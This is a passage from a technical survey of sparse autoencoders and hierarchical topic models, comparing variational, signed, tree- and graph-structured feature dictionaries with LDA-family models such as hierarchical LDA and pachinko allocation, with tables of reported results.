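Li, Panteleev and colleagues later tested three options on GPT-2 using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features across layers. These were an L1 penalty, an isotropic Gaussian prior, and a graph penalty that adds wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² for each pair of linked features. Expanding the square gives the term −2wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, so the graph penalty favours linked features being active together. With positive weights, the penalty cannot represent features that exclude each other.

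| Version | Variance explained | Average activation frequency | Features that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 94.0% | 7% | 93% |
| Isotropic Gaussian prior | 68.7% | 87% | 13% |
| Graph penalty | 93.5% | 15% | 85% |

The graph came from similarities between sentence embeddings. The codes preserved these similarities about equally well with the graph penalty and with L1. Of the 64 nearest neighbours retrieved, 1.34% were correct with the graph penalty and 1.29% with L1, while L1 did slightly better on a score that takes ranking into account.

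Li, Panteleev and colleagues attribute the isotropic version's poor result to its prior. They expect a Gaussian prior with a structured Λ to do at least as well as the graph penalty, but they did not run that version. The favourable results for a correlated Gaussian prior in this line of work therefore all come from toy data, and they do not isolate the effect of the correlations.

### What the variational machinery does alone

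A variational SAE differs from an ordinary one even if its prior has no correlations. Baker and Li (2025) measured this difference in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, using an isotropic prior and TopK selection. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features, 256 active at a time, on a one-layer language model and repeated most configurations with 13 random seeds.

With the variance fixed at 1 and no sampling, the KL term reduces to ½‖μ‖², so the model is a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared activations. The two implementations initially gave different results, but after Baker and Li matched five details, such as the decoder's initial scale, the explained variance differed by only 0.03 percentage points. With a structured prior, the KL term reduces under the same conditions to ½ μᵀΛμ, a penalty that can be added directly to an SAE.

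Sampling caused much more trouble:

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 90.0% |
| Variational code, sampling off | 88.9% |
| Sampling on, weak KL term | 32.9% |
| Sampling on, no KL term | 35.1% |

The variational model adds noise before it selects the largest activations. The smallest noise it allowed had a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the gap between the 256th and 257th largest values in a trained TopK SAE was typically 0.0001. In one trained model, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 selected features, compared with 32 expected by chance. Adding correlations to the prior would probably not help much while noise still changes most of the selection. JumpReLU selected features more consistently, but it explained at most 78.5% of the variance with sampling, compared with 92.1% without.

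Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported that variational SAEs reconstructed activations less well, had more dead features, and were slightly less interpretable. They suspected that the KL term killed features by pushing activations towards zero. The later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. In the ordinary TopK SAE, 75% of features were active less than a tenth as often as they would be under uniform use, but almost none were with the penalty on squared activations.

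Other variational methods may still work. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined an SAE with a variational autoencoder in a different way and obtained sparser codes without worsening reconstruction, on data that included images and language model activations. Baker and Li suggest making the selection random, or using a prior that gives each feature a positive probability of being exactly zero. The Boltzmann prior on the support already has this property.

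### One signed feature for two opposites

A dictionary learner can handle some negative dependence without a matrix. If "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" have opposite directions, an SAE with non-negative activations needs two features for them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a single feature whose activation can be positive or negative. The activation is zero between two learned thresholds, positive above the upper one, and negative below the lower one.

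A signed feature can represent one concept with its positive values and another with its negative values. The two concepts can then never be active together, which has the same effect as an infinitely strong negative coupling between two separate features. If a fraction p of concepts belong to such pairs, the number of features needed falls from H to H(1 − p/2). Concepts that exclude each other but have unrelated directions still need separate features.

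Wieciech and colleagues compared 16,384 signed features with 32,768 ordinary ones at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The ordinary features came from a gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how strongly. At an L0 of 64, the signed version changed variance explained by −0.8 to +2.2 percentage points and reduced the share of dead features by 35 to 82 points. Some of that reduction came from using a smaller dictionary. When the gated SAE had the same width, the reduction was smaller in all six settings, and in one the signed version had 10 points more dead features.

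The readability results were less encouraging. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a feature. One feature responded to "Parent Revolution" on one side and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. Most pairs of rare concepts seldom occur together, so a learner can save space by putting two unrelated concepts on opposite sides of the same feature. Interventions could still push the model in both directions along a signed feature, but the directions need not have opposite meanings. Anyone interpreting such features would have to inspect each side separately.

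### The cost of a full matrix

Peleg and colleagues found the coupling matrix difficult to estimate and use beyond about 1,000 features. A dictionary of 30,000 features has about 450 million distinct pairs (30,000 × 29,999 / 2). At four bytes each, the couplings would take up 1.8 gigabytes. For Gemma-2-2B, there would be about 6.5 times as many couplings as weights in the dictionary's decoder.

Evaluating the couplings is easier than learning them. An input with 50 active features has only 1,225 active pairs, but most of the 450 million pairs almost never occur together. Suppose two features are each active on one token in 10,000. If they are independent, they will occur together about once in 100 million tokens, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no co-occurrences. Finding none is therefore poor evidence of a negative coupling. If one feature accompanies the other 10%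 of the time, they will occur together about 1,000 times in the same sample. Strong positive couplings between rare features are thus much easier to learn than negative ones.

Restricting the matrix reduces the number of parameters:

| Form, for 30,000 features | Numbers to learn | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 450 million | None |
| Sparse, up to 256 neighbours per feature | At most 7.7 million | Omits pairs outside the chosen graph |
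| Low rank, with rank 64 | 1.9 million | Represents many isolated links poorly |
| Banded, with 9 neighbours on each side | 270,000 | Depends on a suitable ordering |
| Blocks of 10 features | 135,000 | Omits links between blocks |

Some evidence from real dictionaries supports blocks. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues found that SAE features that occur together form larger groups, which they call lobes. The interpretability company Goodfire has developed block-sparse featurizers, which learn groups of directions during training. On toy data with known structure, these recovered the groups better than a standard SAE, even when the SAE could use its best-matching directions for each group. Goodfire had previously used an Ising model, a pairwise model of on/off variables, to regroup the features of a trained SAE. But blocks do not suit all data, including Peleg and colleagues'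 image patches, where few cosine patterns occurred together consistently enough to belong to the same block.

A low-rank form gives each feature a short list of numbers and calculates the coupling between two features from their lists. *PolySAE* (2026) uses this method for interactions in the decoder and finds that a rank of 64, meaning 64 numbers per feature, captures most of them. These interactions change what two active features contribute to the reconstruction but not how likely they are to be active together, so PolySAE is not a structured prior. The same method could still make a pairwise prior practical.

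*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, by Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, also uses a sparse graph, but its links join neurons that are active together. The method smooths each feature's direction over this graph, and the researchers report better selective refusal in language models. This is evidence for smoother directions, but it doesn't show whether a graph between features would help. A graph between features would also require a way to choose which pairs to link, because most of the savings disappear if the learner has to try all 450 million.

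## Topics arranged in trees and graphs

A covariance matrix for 100 topics covers 4,950 pairs of topics. A tree over the same topics has only 99 links, because every topic except the root has exactly one parent. Topic modellers have tried trees and also directed graphs, where a topic can have several parents.

### Hierarchical LDA

Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, placed topics at the nodes of a tree and let each document use only the topics along one path. Their model, hierarchical LDA, generates a document in three steps:

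1. Choose a path from the root down to a leaf.
2. Draw proportions for the topics on that path from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each word, pick a level of the path according to these proportions, then pick a word from the topic at that level.

The tree is unknown, so the model needs a prior over trees. One such prior is the nested Chinese restaurant process, in which each document takes existing branches with probability proportional to their past use. If n earlier documents have reached a node and nᵢ of them took branch i, the next document takes branch i with probability nᵢ/(n + γ) and starts a new branch with probability γ/(n + γ). A larger γ therefore produces more branches. The same rule applies at the next node, counting only the documents that reached it.

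The table shows an example with γ = 1 and three levels. The first document has to create a path, which we call biology → genetics. The second happens to start a new topic, disease, under biology. The third starts a new branch at the root, astronomy → X-ray astronomy.

| Path | Second document | Third document | Fourth document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology → genetics | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
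| Biology → disease | – | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Biology → a new topic | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Astronomy → X-ray astronomy | – | – | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Astronomy → a new topic | – | – | 1/8 |
| A new branch at the root | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

New branches become rarer as documents accumulate. With γ = 1, the root has about 7.5 branches on average after 1,000 documents.

A Gibbs sampler fits the model by combining these probabilities with the evidence from the words. It alternates between redrawing each word's level and redrawing each document's whole path. The candidate paths are all the existing ones, plus a new path branching off from each node above the leaves.

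The paths encourage general topics near the root and specific ones further down, although the prior doesn't label topics as either. All documents share the root, so the root topic fits best when it contains words common to every document, while a topic further down is used only by the documents in its branch. In *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies*, Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) fitted the model to 536 computer science abstracts. The root topic collected words such as "the" and "of", and the topics below it covered databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking.

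A parent topic in this model holds the vocabulary its children share, rather than a summary of them, so the children need not repeat it. A genetics article can take general words from the biology topic and specialised ones from the genetics topic. The prior adds no penalty for also using the parent topic, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty does, so an SAE can lower its loss through absorption.

### Recovering a known tree

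Blei, Griffiths and colleagues tested whether their sampler could find the right tree on data generated by the model itself, which is a favourable condition because real documents do not come from the model. They used five tree shapes and simulated 50 collections for each, with 100 documents of 1,000 words per collection. The sampler often got stuck in poor solutions, so they restarted it 25 times in each experiment and kept the best run. Depending on the shape, it recovered the exact tree in 30% to 70% of the collections and was at most one leaf off in 70% to 88%. In a later test with ten simulated collections, Blei and colleagues found one case where the wrong tree had a higher posterior probability than the true one. They attributed this error to the limited amount of data, and a better search could not have corrected it.

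They also compared hierarchical LDA with ordinary LDA on the computer science abstracts. Hierarchical LDA inferred about 140 topics and predicted held-out abstracts better than LDA did with any of the similar topic counts they tried. They still expected LDA to perform better on large collections, because it can combine any topics. The abstracts averaged only about 127 words, so restricting each one to a single path probably did little harm.

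They also judged the tree's topics more readable, because the LDA topics they printed were full of words such as "the" and "of". This advantage does not require a tree, since the asymmetric Dirichlet prior described earlier gathered most such words into a single topic without connecting the topics.

### What a single path forbids

In the example above, no document can use both genetics and disease, because they lie on different paths. The prior allows only extreme forms of dependence. A document that uses a topic also has that topic's parent on its path, and it can never use the topic's siblings. The prior cannot represent two topics that often occur together but also occur apart, unless the tree places one above the other.

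*Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with single-path models using a news story about an injured player and a medical journal article about a sports injury. Both need words from sports and from medicine. A single-path model has to place one subject under the other or create a combined topic. Since other documents concern only sports or only medicine, medical words end up in several parts of the tree, and the model learns each copy from only some of the relevant documents.

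The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process lets each word follow its own path down a tree of topics. All documents share one tree, but each document has its own branch probabilities, which vary around the shared ones. At each node, a word either takes its topic from that node or continues down, with probabilities specific to the document.

For example, suppose 80% of a document's words enter the biology branch. Of these, 30% stop at biology, and the rest split 60 to 40 between genetics and disease. Biology accounts for 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the document, genetics for 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34%, and disease for 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 22%. A parameter β controls how widely a document's words spread over the branches. As β approaches zero, all the words in a document take the same path, and the model reduces to the single-path version.

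Paisley and colleagues compared the two priors on three collections of abstracts. The table gives the log likelihood per word on held-out text, where higher is better.

| Collection | Abstracts | Average words | One path per word, variational | One path per document, variational | One path per document, Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | 45 | −5.405 | −5.433 | −5.392 |
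| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | 108 | −5.674 | −5.843 | −5.783 |
| *PNAS* | 5,000 | 179 | −6.304 | −6.574 | −6.496 |

On the *PNAS* abstracts, the more flexible model has about 17% lower perplexity than the better single-path version. On the smallest collection, the single-path model with Gibbs sampling does slightly better. The flexible model's advantage seems to grow with the size of the collection. Paisley and colleagues also link it to document length, but their average of 45 words for the *Journal of the ACM* is doubtful. Blei and colleagues counted about 68,000 words in what appear to be the same 536 abstracts, or about 127 each. When Paisley and colleagues fitted a three-level tree to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, each article used about 12 topics, while a single path would have allowed only three.

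The relaxed prior still favours some combinations over others. Genetics and disease both receive words through the biology branch, so their shares tend to rise together when a document has more biology. Sports and medicine have no common ancestor except the root. The prior allows a document to mix them, but it cannot represent a positive correlation between them, whereas a covariance matrix could.

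### Pachinko allocation

A directed graph can represent such a link by giving a topic more than one parent. *Pachinko Allocation* (Li and McCallum, 2006) uses a graph of this kind. To generate each word, the model starts at the root and samples one node after another until it reaches an entry in the vocabulary. An upper node is a distribution over lower nodes, just as an ordinary topic is a distribution over words. LDA is the special case with a single layer of topics between the root and the words.

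Li and McCallum give an example in which cooking often occurs with health, while health, insurance and drugs often occur together. One upper node can link cooking and health, and another can link health, insurance and drugs, so health has two parents. Let the cooking-and-health node send 60% of its words to cooking and 40% to health, and let the other node send 40% to health and 30% each to insurance and drugs. (In the full model, these splits also vary between documents.) Two documents that use the upper nodes in different proportions then have the following topic shares:

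| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking-and-health node | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Health, insurance and drugs node | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cooking | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Health | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Insurance | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Drugs | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Insurance and drugs rise together, cooking falls, and health is common in both documents. One upper node can link three or more topics, whereas a covariance matrix relates topics only in pairs.

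Li and McCallum tested pachinko allocation using a fixed graph with a root, a layer of "super-topics", a layer of "sub-topics", and the words. Every super-topic was linked to every sub-topic, and the model learned the strength of each link. They fitted the model to three-quarters of 1,647 abstracts from a machine learning conference and tested its predictions on the rest. LDA did best with 40 topics, the correlated topic model with 60, and pachinko allocation with 160 sub-topics and 50 super-topics. Pachinko allocation predicted better than LDA at every number of topics tried. With few topics, the correlated topic model did better than both, but its best result was slightly below pachinko allocation's best.

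The correlated topic model did much worse than the others when Li and McCallum reduced the training data. They suggest that it had too many parameters to learn. At the 160 topics used in that test, its covariance matrix has 12,880 distinct entries, while pachinko allocation has 8,000 link strengths. The fitting methods may also have contributed. Li and McCallum fitted pachinko allocation, their own model, with Gibbs sampling, while the usual method for the correlated topic model at the time was Blei and Lafferty's, which later proved erratic. The difference in parameter counts also depends on the size of the models. With 100 topics and 50 super-topics, the counts are almost equal, at 5,050 and 5,000.

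These likelihood results are probably more reliable than those for hierarchical LDA. Blei and colleagues estimated likelihoods with a harmonic mean over samples, a method Li and McCallum avoided because it is unstable.

### Sixteen pairs or nineteen?

Li and McCallum also asked five people to compare topics from pachinko allocation and LDA. The judges saw 25 pairs, each with a sub-topic and a similar LDA topic in random order and without labels, and chose the more coherent and specific topic. In one pair, four of the five preferred the sub-topic with "motion", "detection", "scene" and "segmentation" to an LDA topic that included "multiple", "local", "generated" and "noisy".

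| Agreement among the five judges | Pachinko allocation preferred | LDA preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 pairs | 0 pairs |
| At least four | 8 | 3 |
| At least three | 16 | 9 |

The paper's text says that a majority preferred pachinko allocation in 19 pairs, but its table has 16. The table is more likely to be right, because its counts of 16 and 9 add up to the total of 25 pairs. The lower count is weaker evidence of a preference. If the judges had no real preference, 19 or more pairs would favour pachinko allocation less than 1% of the time, but 16 or more would do so about 11% of the time.

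The test also excluded pairs that shared fewer than five of their top 20 words, so it did not cover topics that only one of the models found. It did not include the correlated topic model either, whose topics readers later found less coherent than LDA's. The test is some evidence that modelling correlation need not make topics less readable, but does not show that a graph is more readable than a covariance matrix.

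The judges saw only sub-topics, so they did not evaluate the super-topics, which represent correlation in the model. A super-topic in this version has no words of its own, so a reader has to infer its meaning from its strongest links. *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation* gives the upper nodes their own word distributions, as in hierarchical LDA, and reports better predictions on held-out documents.

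### Measuring whether a tree is any good

The topics in a tree can be readable but in the wrong places. Ordinary coherence scores ignore the relation between parent and child, as *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach* (2021) points out. *Modeling topic hierarchies with the recursive Chinese restaurant process* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proposed two measures, specialisation and affinity, that later work adopted.

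Specialisation is the cosine distance between a topic's word distribution and that of the whole collection, and it should increase with depth in the tree. Suppose the collection has three words, "the", "gene" and "galaxy", with frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A root topic with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a specialisation of about 0.04, and a genetics topic with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0 has a specialisation of about 0.60. Affinity measures whether a parent resembles its own children more than it resembles other topics at the children's level.

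*HyHTM* (2023) found that hierarchical LDA's topics became more specialised with depth but were poorly related to their parents. This is partly a consequence of the design, because a child topic does not need to repeat its parent's vocabulary. In an ideal tree of this kind, "cell" might appear only in the biology topic and "allele" only in its child topic, genetics, so a measure based on shared words would show no relation between them. However, *HyHTM* also bases its criticism on an inspection of the topics, so the measure alone does not explain the finding.

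Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, describe three common failures in recent neural models:

- **Unrelated children:** a topic about the army had children containing "game", "music" and "school".
- **Children no more specific than their parent:** a parent and its children were all about image segmentation, at the same level of detail.
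- **Repetitive siblings:** two children of the same parent had largely the same words.

They trace the lack of specificity to how these models reconstruct documents. Some models build each upper topic as a weighted sum of the lowest topics, and others use all levels together, so nothing makes the levels differ. They argue that the other two failures arise because the models do not constrain the links, which lets many children attach to a few parents.

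Wu and colleagues measure relatedness by applying NPMI, the co-occurrence score described earlier, to words from a parent topic and its child. They measure repetition by counting the top words two topics share. On *New York Times* articles, all eight models they compared, including their own model, TraCo, scored below zero for relatedness. One rival came close to TraCo on relatedness (−0.026 against −0.021), but its sibling topics were much more repetitive, with a diversity score of 0.351 against 0.946.

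TraCo had the best scores overall, but its training objective pulls child topics towards their parent topics and discourages overlap in the words used at neighbouring levels. The scores measure much the same properties, so they are weak evidence that a reader would find the tree more accurate.

Tests with human judges or existing labels provide a more independent check. In *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies* (2014), judges saw a parent topic and several candidate children, and tried to pick out the child that belonged elsewhere. The 160 questions tested the links between parent and child topics, which ordinary word intrusion does not. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) uses collections whose documents already have broad category labels. It checks whether a document's mixture of specific topics is closer to the average for its own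 category than to the average for any other. This works only where a suitable set of categories already exists.

### One parent or several

Features can also be arranged in a tree or a graph. The word "short" starts with S and also describes size. A tree would have to put "short" under one of these concepts or split it into two features, much as medical words end up in several parts of a single-path topic tree. A graph could keep one feature with two parents.

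The graph's flexibility also makes it harder to verify. A tree over 100 topics has 99 links for a person to check, and documents can contradict a single-path tree. For example, an article that is half about genetics and half about disease is evidence against placing those topics on separate branches. Li and McCallum's graph with 50 super-topics and 100 sub-topics has 5,000 links between those layers, and no article contradicts it outright because it gives every mixture of topics some probability. In *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation*, Li, Blei and McCallum (2012) acknowledge that the right structure is harder to determine for pachinko allocation than for LDA, and they propose a prior that learns the number of topics from the data. Someone still has to check whether the learned links are real.

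## Sparse autoencoders that learn trees and graphs of features

The simplest hierarchical SAEs only order their features from general to specific. Later designs add parent-child links, and the most flexible one lets a feature such as "short" have more than one parent. All of these designs are meant to keep general features active when specific ones fire. In a flat SAE, which has no structure among its features, absorption often prevents this.

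### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before it. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained a version whose dictionaries have 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the features outside it, so the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖²

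where x̂₁ uses only the active features among the first 2,048, x̂₂ those among the first 6,144, and so on.

The extra terms increase the loss when absorption occurs. Suppose again that a text about a cat has the activation vector (1, 0) and a text about a dog has (1, 1), and that a quarter of the texts are about dogs. The inner dictionary has one feature and the full dictionary has two. The table shows the average squared error, leaving out the sparsity penalty and the constant vector.

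| Inner feature | Error of inner dictionary | Error of full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, but silent on dogs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Animal, active on cats and dogs | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One part animal to 0.16 parts dog | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Absorption doubles the error, but a slightly mixed feature gives the lowest error because the inner dictionary has too few features for both concepts. This shortage causes hedging, so the design seems to replace some absorption with some hedging.

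On Gemma-2-2B, Shen and colleagues measured an absorption score of 12.71 for the Matryoshka SAE and 51.39 for a flat one, where lower is better. The Matryoshka SAE also explained slightly more of the variance, 68.0% compared with 66.8%. However, researchers cannot tell from the ordering which specific feature belongs under which general one, so they have to work that out after training by comparing when the features fire.

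### Hierarchy through the encoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues changed the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations at once, whereas their matching pursuit SAE computes them one at a time:

1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the input.
2. Use that inner product as the feature's activation, and subtract the feature's contribution from the input.
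3. Repeat with what remains, up to a fixed number of features.

The remainder is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, so the next feature describes something that the previous one left out. If an activation vector is (3, 1), with animal as the first coordinate and dog as the second, the encoder picks animal first, which leaves (0, 1), and then picks dog. The encoder can therefore pick broad features before their refinements without any explicit links between them.

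The encoder does not prevent absorption, though. If the dictionary also has a composite feature in the direction of (3, 1), its inner product with the input is about 3.16, so the encoder picks it first. This leaves no residual, and the animal feature does not activate. This fits the results in *Tree SAE*, where the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed GPT-2 activations better than three other designs but had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE.

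Tests on images gave a similar result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Matching pursuit left 6% of the variance unexplained, and TopK left 11%. But the matching pursuit features fired together so rarely that the usual method of finding parent and child features produced an empty graph.

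### A small SAE under each parent

Two different designs are called "hierarchical SAE". In the one by Muchane and colleagues, each top-level feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature fires. Grandien and colleagues trained a version with 361 top-level features and 16 children for each, for 6,137 features in total. On each image, 32 top-level features fire, and each activates one of its children. The model therefore needs to compute only 512 of the 5,776 children. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a small L1 penalty and a penalty that favours perpendicular directions.

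A dog feature under an animal feature can fire only when the animal feature does, so the autoencoder can no longer replace the pair with a single active feature. But every parent has 16 children, whatever its concept, and one of them fires whenever the parent does, even if the image shows nothing more specific than the parent's concept.

On CLIP embeddings, this SAE reconstructed almost as well as TopK, leaving 11.5% of the variance unexplained compared with 11.0%. Its child features were much less convincing. The architecture guaranteed that parent and child fired together, but not that their meanings were related. One parent responded to pictures of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that subject, and the images that most strongly activated one of them had no visible theme.

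### Several SAEs with parent links

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also calls its design a hierarchical SAE, but it consists of four complete SAEs, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE reconstructs the same activation vector by itself. A feature in one SAE can have a parent in the next smaller one.

If fᵢ is the contribution of feature i, its activation times its direction, the loss is the sum of the four ordinary SAE losses plus

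0.01 × Σ ‖f_parent − Σ f_child‖²

where the outer sum runs over all parents and the inner one over a parent's children. A parent is therefore a summary of its children, unlike a parent topic in hierarchical LDA. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions 5% of the time, which pushes the two to be interchangeable.

Every 5,000 steps, the method reassigns each child to the parent with the most similar encoder weights. The 20% of features with the weakest matches stay without a parent. One of the resulting trees has a feature for science, technology and research at the top and a feature for scientific disciplines below it. The disciplines feature has one child for words such as "science" and "scientists" and another for names such as "biology" and "physics".

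Luo and colleagues compared their method with four SAEs that they trained separately and linked afterwards, using activations from Gemma-2-2B:

| | Linked afterwards | Trained with links |
|---|---|---|
| Parent active when the child is | 66.2% | 76.9% |
| Child active when the parent is | 34.3% | 43.2% |
| Variance explained, average of the four SAEs | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Absorption, 16,384 features | 15.6% | 7.8% |
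| Automated interpretability score, 16,384 features | 0.861 | 0.869 |

The links reduced absorption in the widest SAE with almost no loss in reconstruction. In the narrowest, absorption was already rare and rose slightly, from 1.2% to 1.7%. The interpretability scores hardly changed.

The hierarchy is also far from strict. A child fires without its parent 23% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 65% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Some of these failures may come from the method, and others from features that do not belong in a hierarchy. When Luo and colleagues forced every feature to have a parent, the mismatch between parents' and children's activity increased from 21.3 to 24.0. Removing the loss term for the links raised it to 29.7, while removing the random replacements raised it only to 22.2.

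### One dictionary arranged as a tree

Tree SAE uses a single dictionary and arranges its features in layers. A feature has either no parent or one parent in an earlier layer. If the encoder gives a feature the activation z, the final activation is

z, if the feature has no parent or its parent is active; 0 otherwise.

The loss has the same nested form as the Matryoshka SAE's, with one term per layer, plus a term that helps revive features that no longer fire.

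*Tree SAE* shows that the activation rule alone permits meaningless links. One feature had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, so many other features were active only when it was. Another parent responded to time words such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The pair satisfied the rule because the time feature was faintly active on those political words.

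The paper therefore adds a reconstruction condition. A linear probe trained to detect the inputs on which the child fires gives a direction d* for the child's concept. A pair's score is the smaller of the inner products of d* with the child's direction and with the parent's direction, so a pair scores high only if both features help represent the child's concept. The time feature scores well with its more specific time-related children, but poorly with the political one.

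Training does not compute this score. The nested loss encourages the same property indirectly. Suppose the parent's direction p and the child's direction c are perpendicular, and d* has length one. With the best activations, the error of the full reconstruction is

1 − (p·d*)² − (c·d*)²

which is zero if the child's direction alone matches d*, even if the parent contributes nothing. The nested loss adds the parent's own error, 1 − (p·d*)². The total is then 1 if only the child matches, and 0.5 if both contribute equally. It would be zero if the parent matched d* exactly, but the same parent also has to represent its other children.

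Gating can leave children under parents that seldom fire, where they receive little training. The method periodically moves inactive children to parents with a large accumulated loss, aiming to give every child a large share of its parent's loss. For example, if four children are to be placed under two parents with losses of 12 and 5, three go to the first and one to the second, so each child's share is 4 under the first parent and 5 under the second. In one test, this reduced inactive features in the third layer from 8% to almost none. *Tree SAE* still lists inactive features as a remaining weakness of the rigid structure.

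On GPT-2, with about 24,600 features, Tree SAE produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the Matryoshka, matching pursuit and TopK SAEs did. Its absorption was similar to the Matryoshka SAE's. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not duplicates of one another. Some of its links failed the reconstruction condition.

### Letting the data choose the parents

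Shen and colleagues designed the Adaptive Graph SAE so that a feature can have zero to three parents. Pachinko allocation also allows several parents. The Adaptive Graph SAE has four SAEs of the same sizes as Luo and colleagues', but a link can join any two features, in the same SAE or in different ones, as long as the links don't form a loop.

The method judges each set of parents as a whole. For "short", it would consider "starts with S" and "size" together, and accept the pair only if it meets four conditions:

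- All the parents are active on at least 40% of the inputs where the child is active.
- The parents' combined contribution resembles the child's.
- This resemblance is greater than for any smaller subset of the parents, and for every other set of the same size that the method considers.
- Adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction.

The resemblance score is

1 − average of ‖f_child − Σ f_parent‖² / average of ‖f_child‖²

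over the inputs where the child is active. Suppose "short" contributes (1, 1, 0.5), "starts with S" contributes (1, 0, 0), and "size" contributes (0, 1, 0). Both parents together score about 0.89, while either alone scores 0.44, so the pair wins. The remaining 0.5 is the child's own content.

This score requires the child's direction to overlap with its parents' directions. If the animal feature contributes (1, 0) and the dog feature only (0, 1), the score is −1, and the method finds no link even though every dog is an animal. The problem is less severe between separate SAEs, because a dog feature in one SAE may have to represent the animal content as well. In the final graph for Gemma-2-2B, only 0.33% of the links joined features in the same SAE. Most links therefore connect features from different descriptions of the same activation, not features that combine to form one description.

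Training alternates between finding the graph and updating the features. The loss adds a structural term, averaged over the linked children, to the reconstruction error. This term rewards parents that predict the child's content, predict it better than rival sets of parents, and are active when the child is. It also penalises a child whose own content becomes too small.

The method uses the links to correct absorption. In the earlier example, the composite dog feature has direction (0.71, 0.71) and activation 1.41. The method splits the direction into 0.71 times the animal direction and a remainder of (0, 0.71). Multiplying both parts by 1.41 gives one unit of animal and one unit of dog, as in the code with separate features. Training can then adjust the shared animal part and the dog part separately. In an isolated test on a trained SAE, one round of this correction lowered absorption from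 42.1% to 28.1%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0.

After each round, the method adds features for recurring errors and recomputes the whole graph. It stops when the graph and the features have nearly stopped changing. On Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of the features had no links, 12% had only children, 18% had one parent, and 5% had two or three. One feature for appellants in lawsuits had three parents, which responded to appeals courts, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a case. The child was active 98.7% of the time when all three parents were active, while each parent alone predicted it less than 40% of the time.

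### The Adaptive Graph SAE against its rivals

Shen and colleagues trained all the competing methods themselves. Of the 24 concepts in their toy data, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could occur only when all its parents did. They also prepared 32 false relations, such as links to grandparents or to merely correlated concepts.

| Method | Concepts found | Complete parent sets found | False relations rejected |
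|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 24 | 8 | – |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 | – |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Luo and colleagues | 23 | 10 | 25 |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 24 | 24 | 32 |

The flat and Matryoshka SAEs have no links, so they get the eight parentless concepts right by default. The toy data were also easy, with 24 dimensions for 24 concepts, no noise, and only about 1.4 concepts per input. The flat SAE found all 24 concepts, so structure was not needed to find them in this case, and three of the four structured designs found fewer.

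The main comparison used Gemma-2-2B. Here, the flat method consists of four separately trained SAEs with a graph added afterwards.

| Method | Variance explained | L0 | Absorption (lower is better) | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAEs | 66.8% | 50.0 | 51.39 | 80.03 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 68.0% | 50.0 | 12.71 | 81.02 |
| Luo and colleagues | 66.5% | 50.0 | 10.24 | 79.90 |
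| Tree SAE | 66.3% | 40.8 | 5.11 | 75.14 |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 67.0% | 50.1 | 9.16 | 86.44 |

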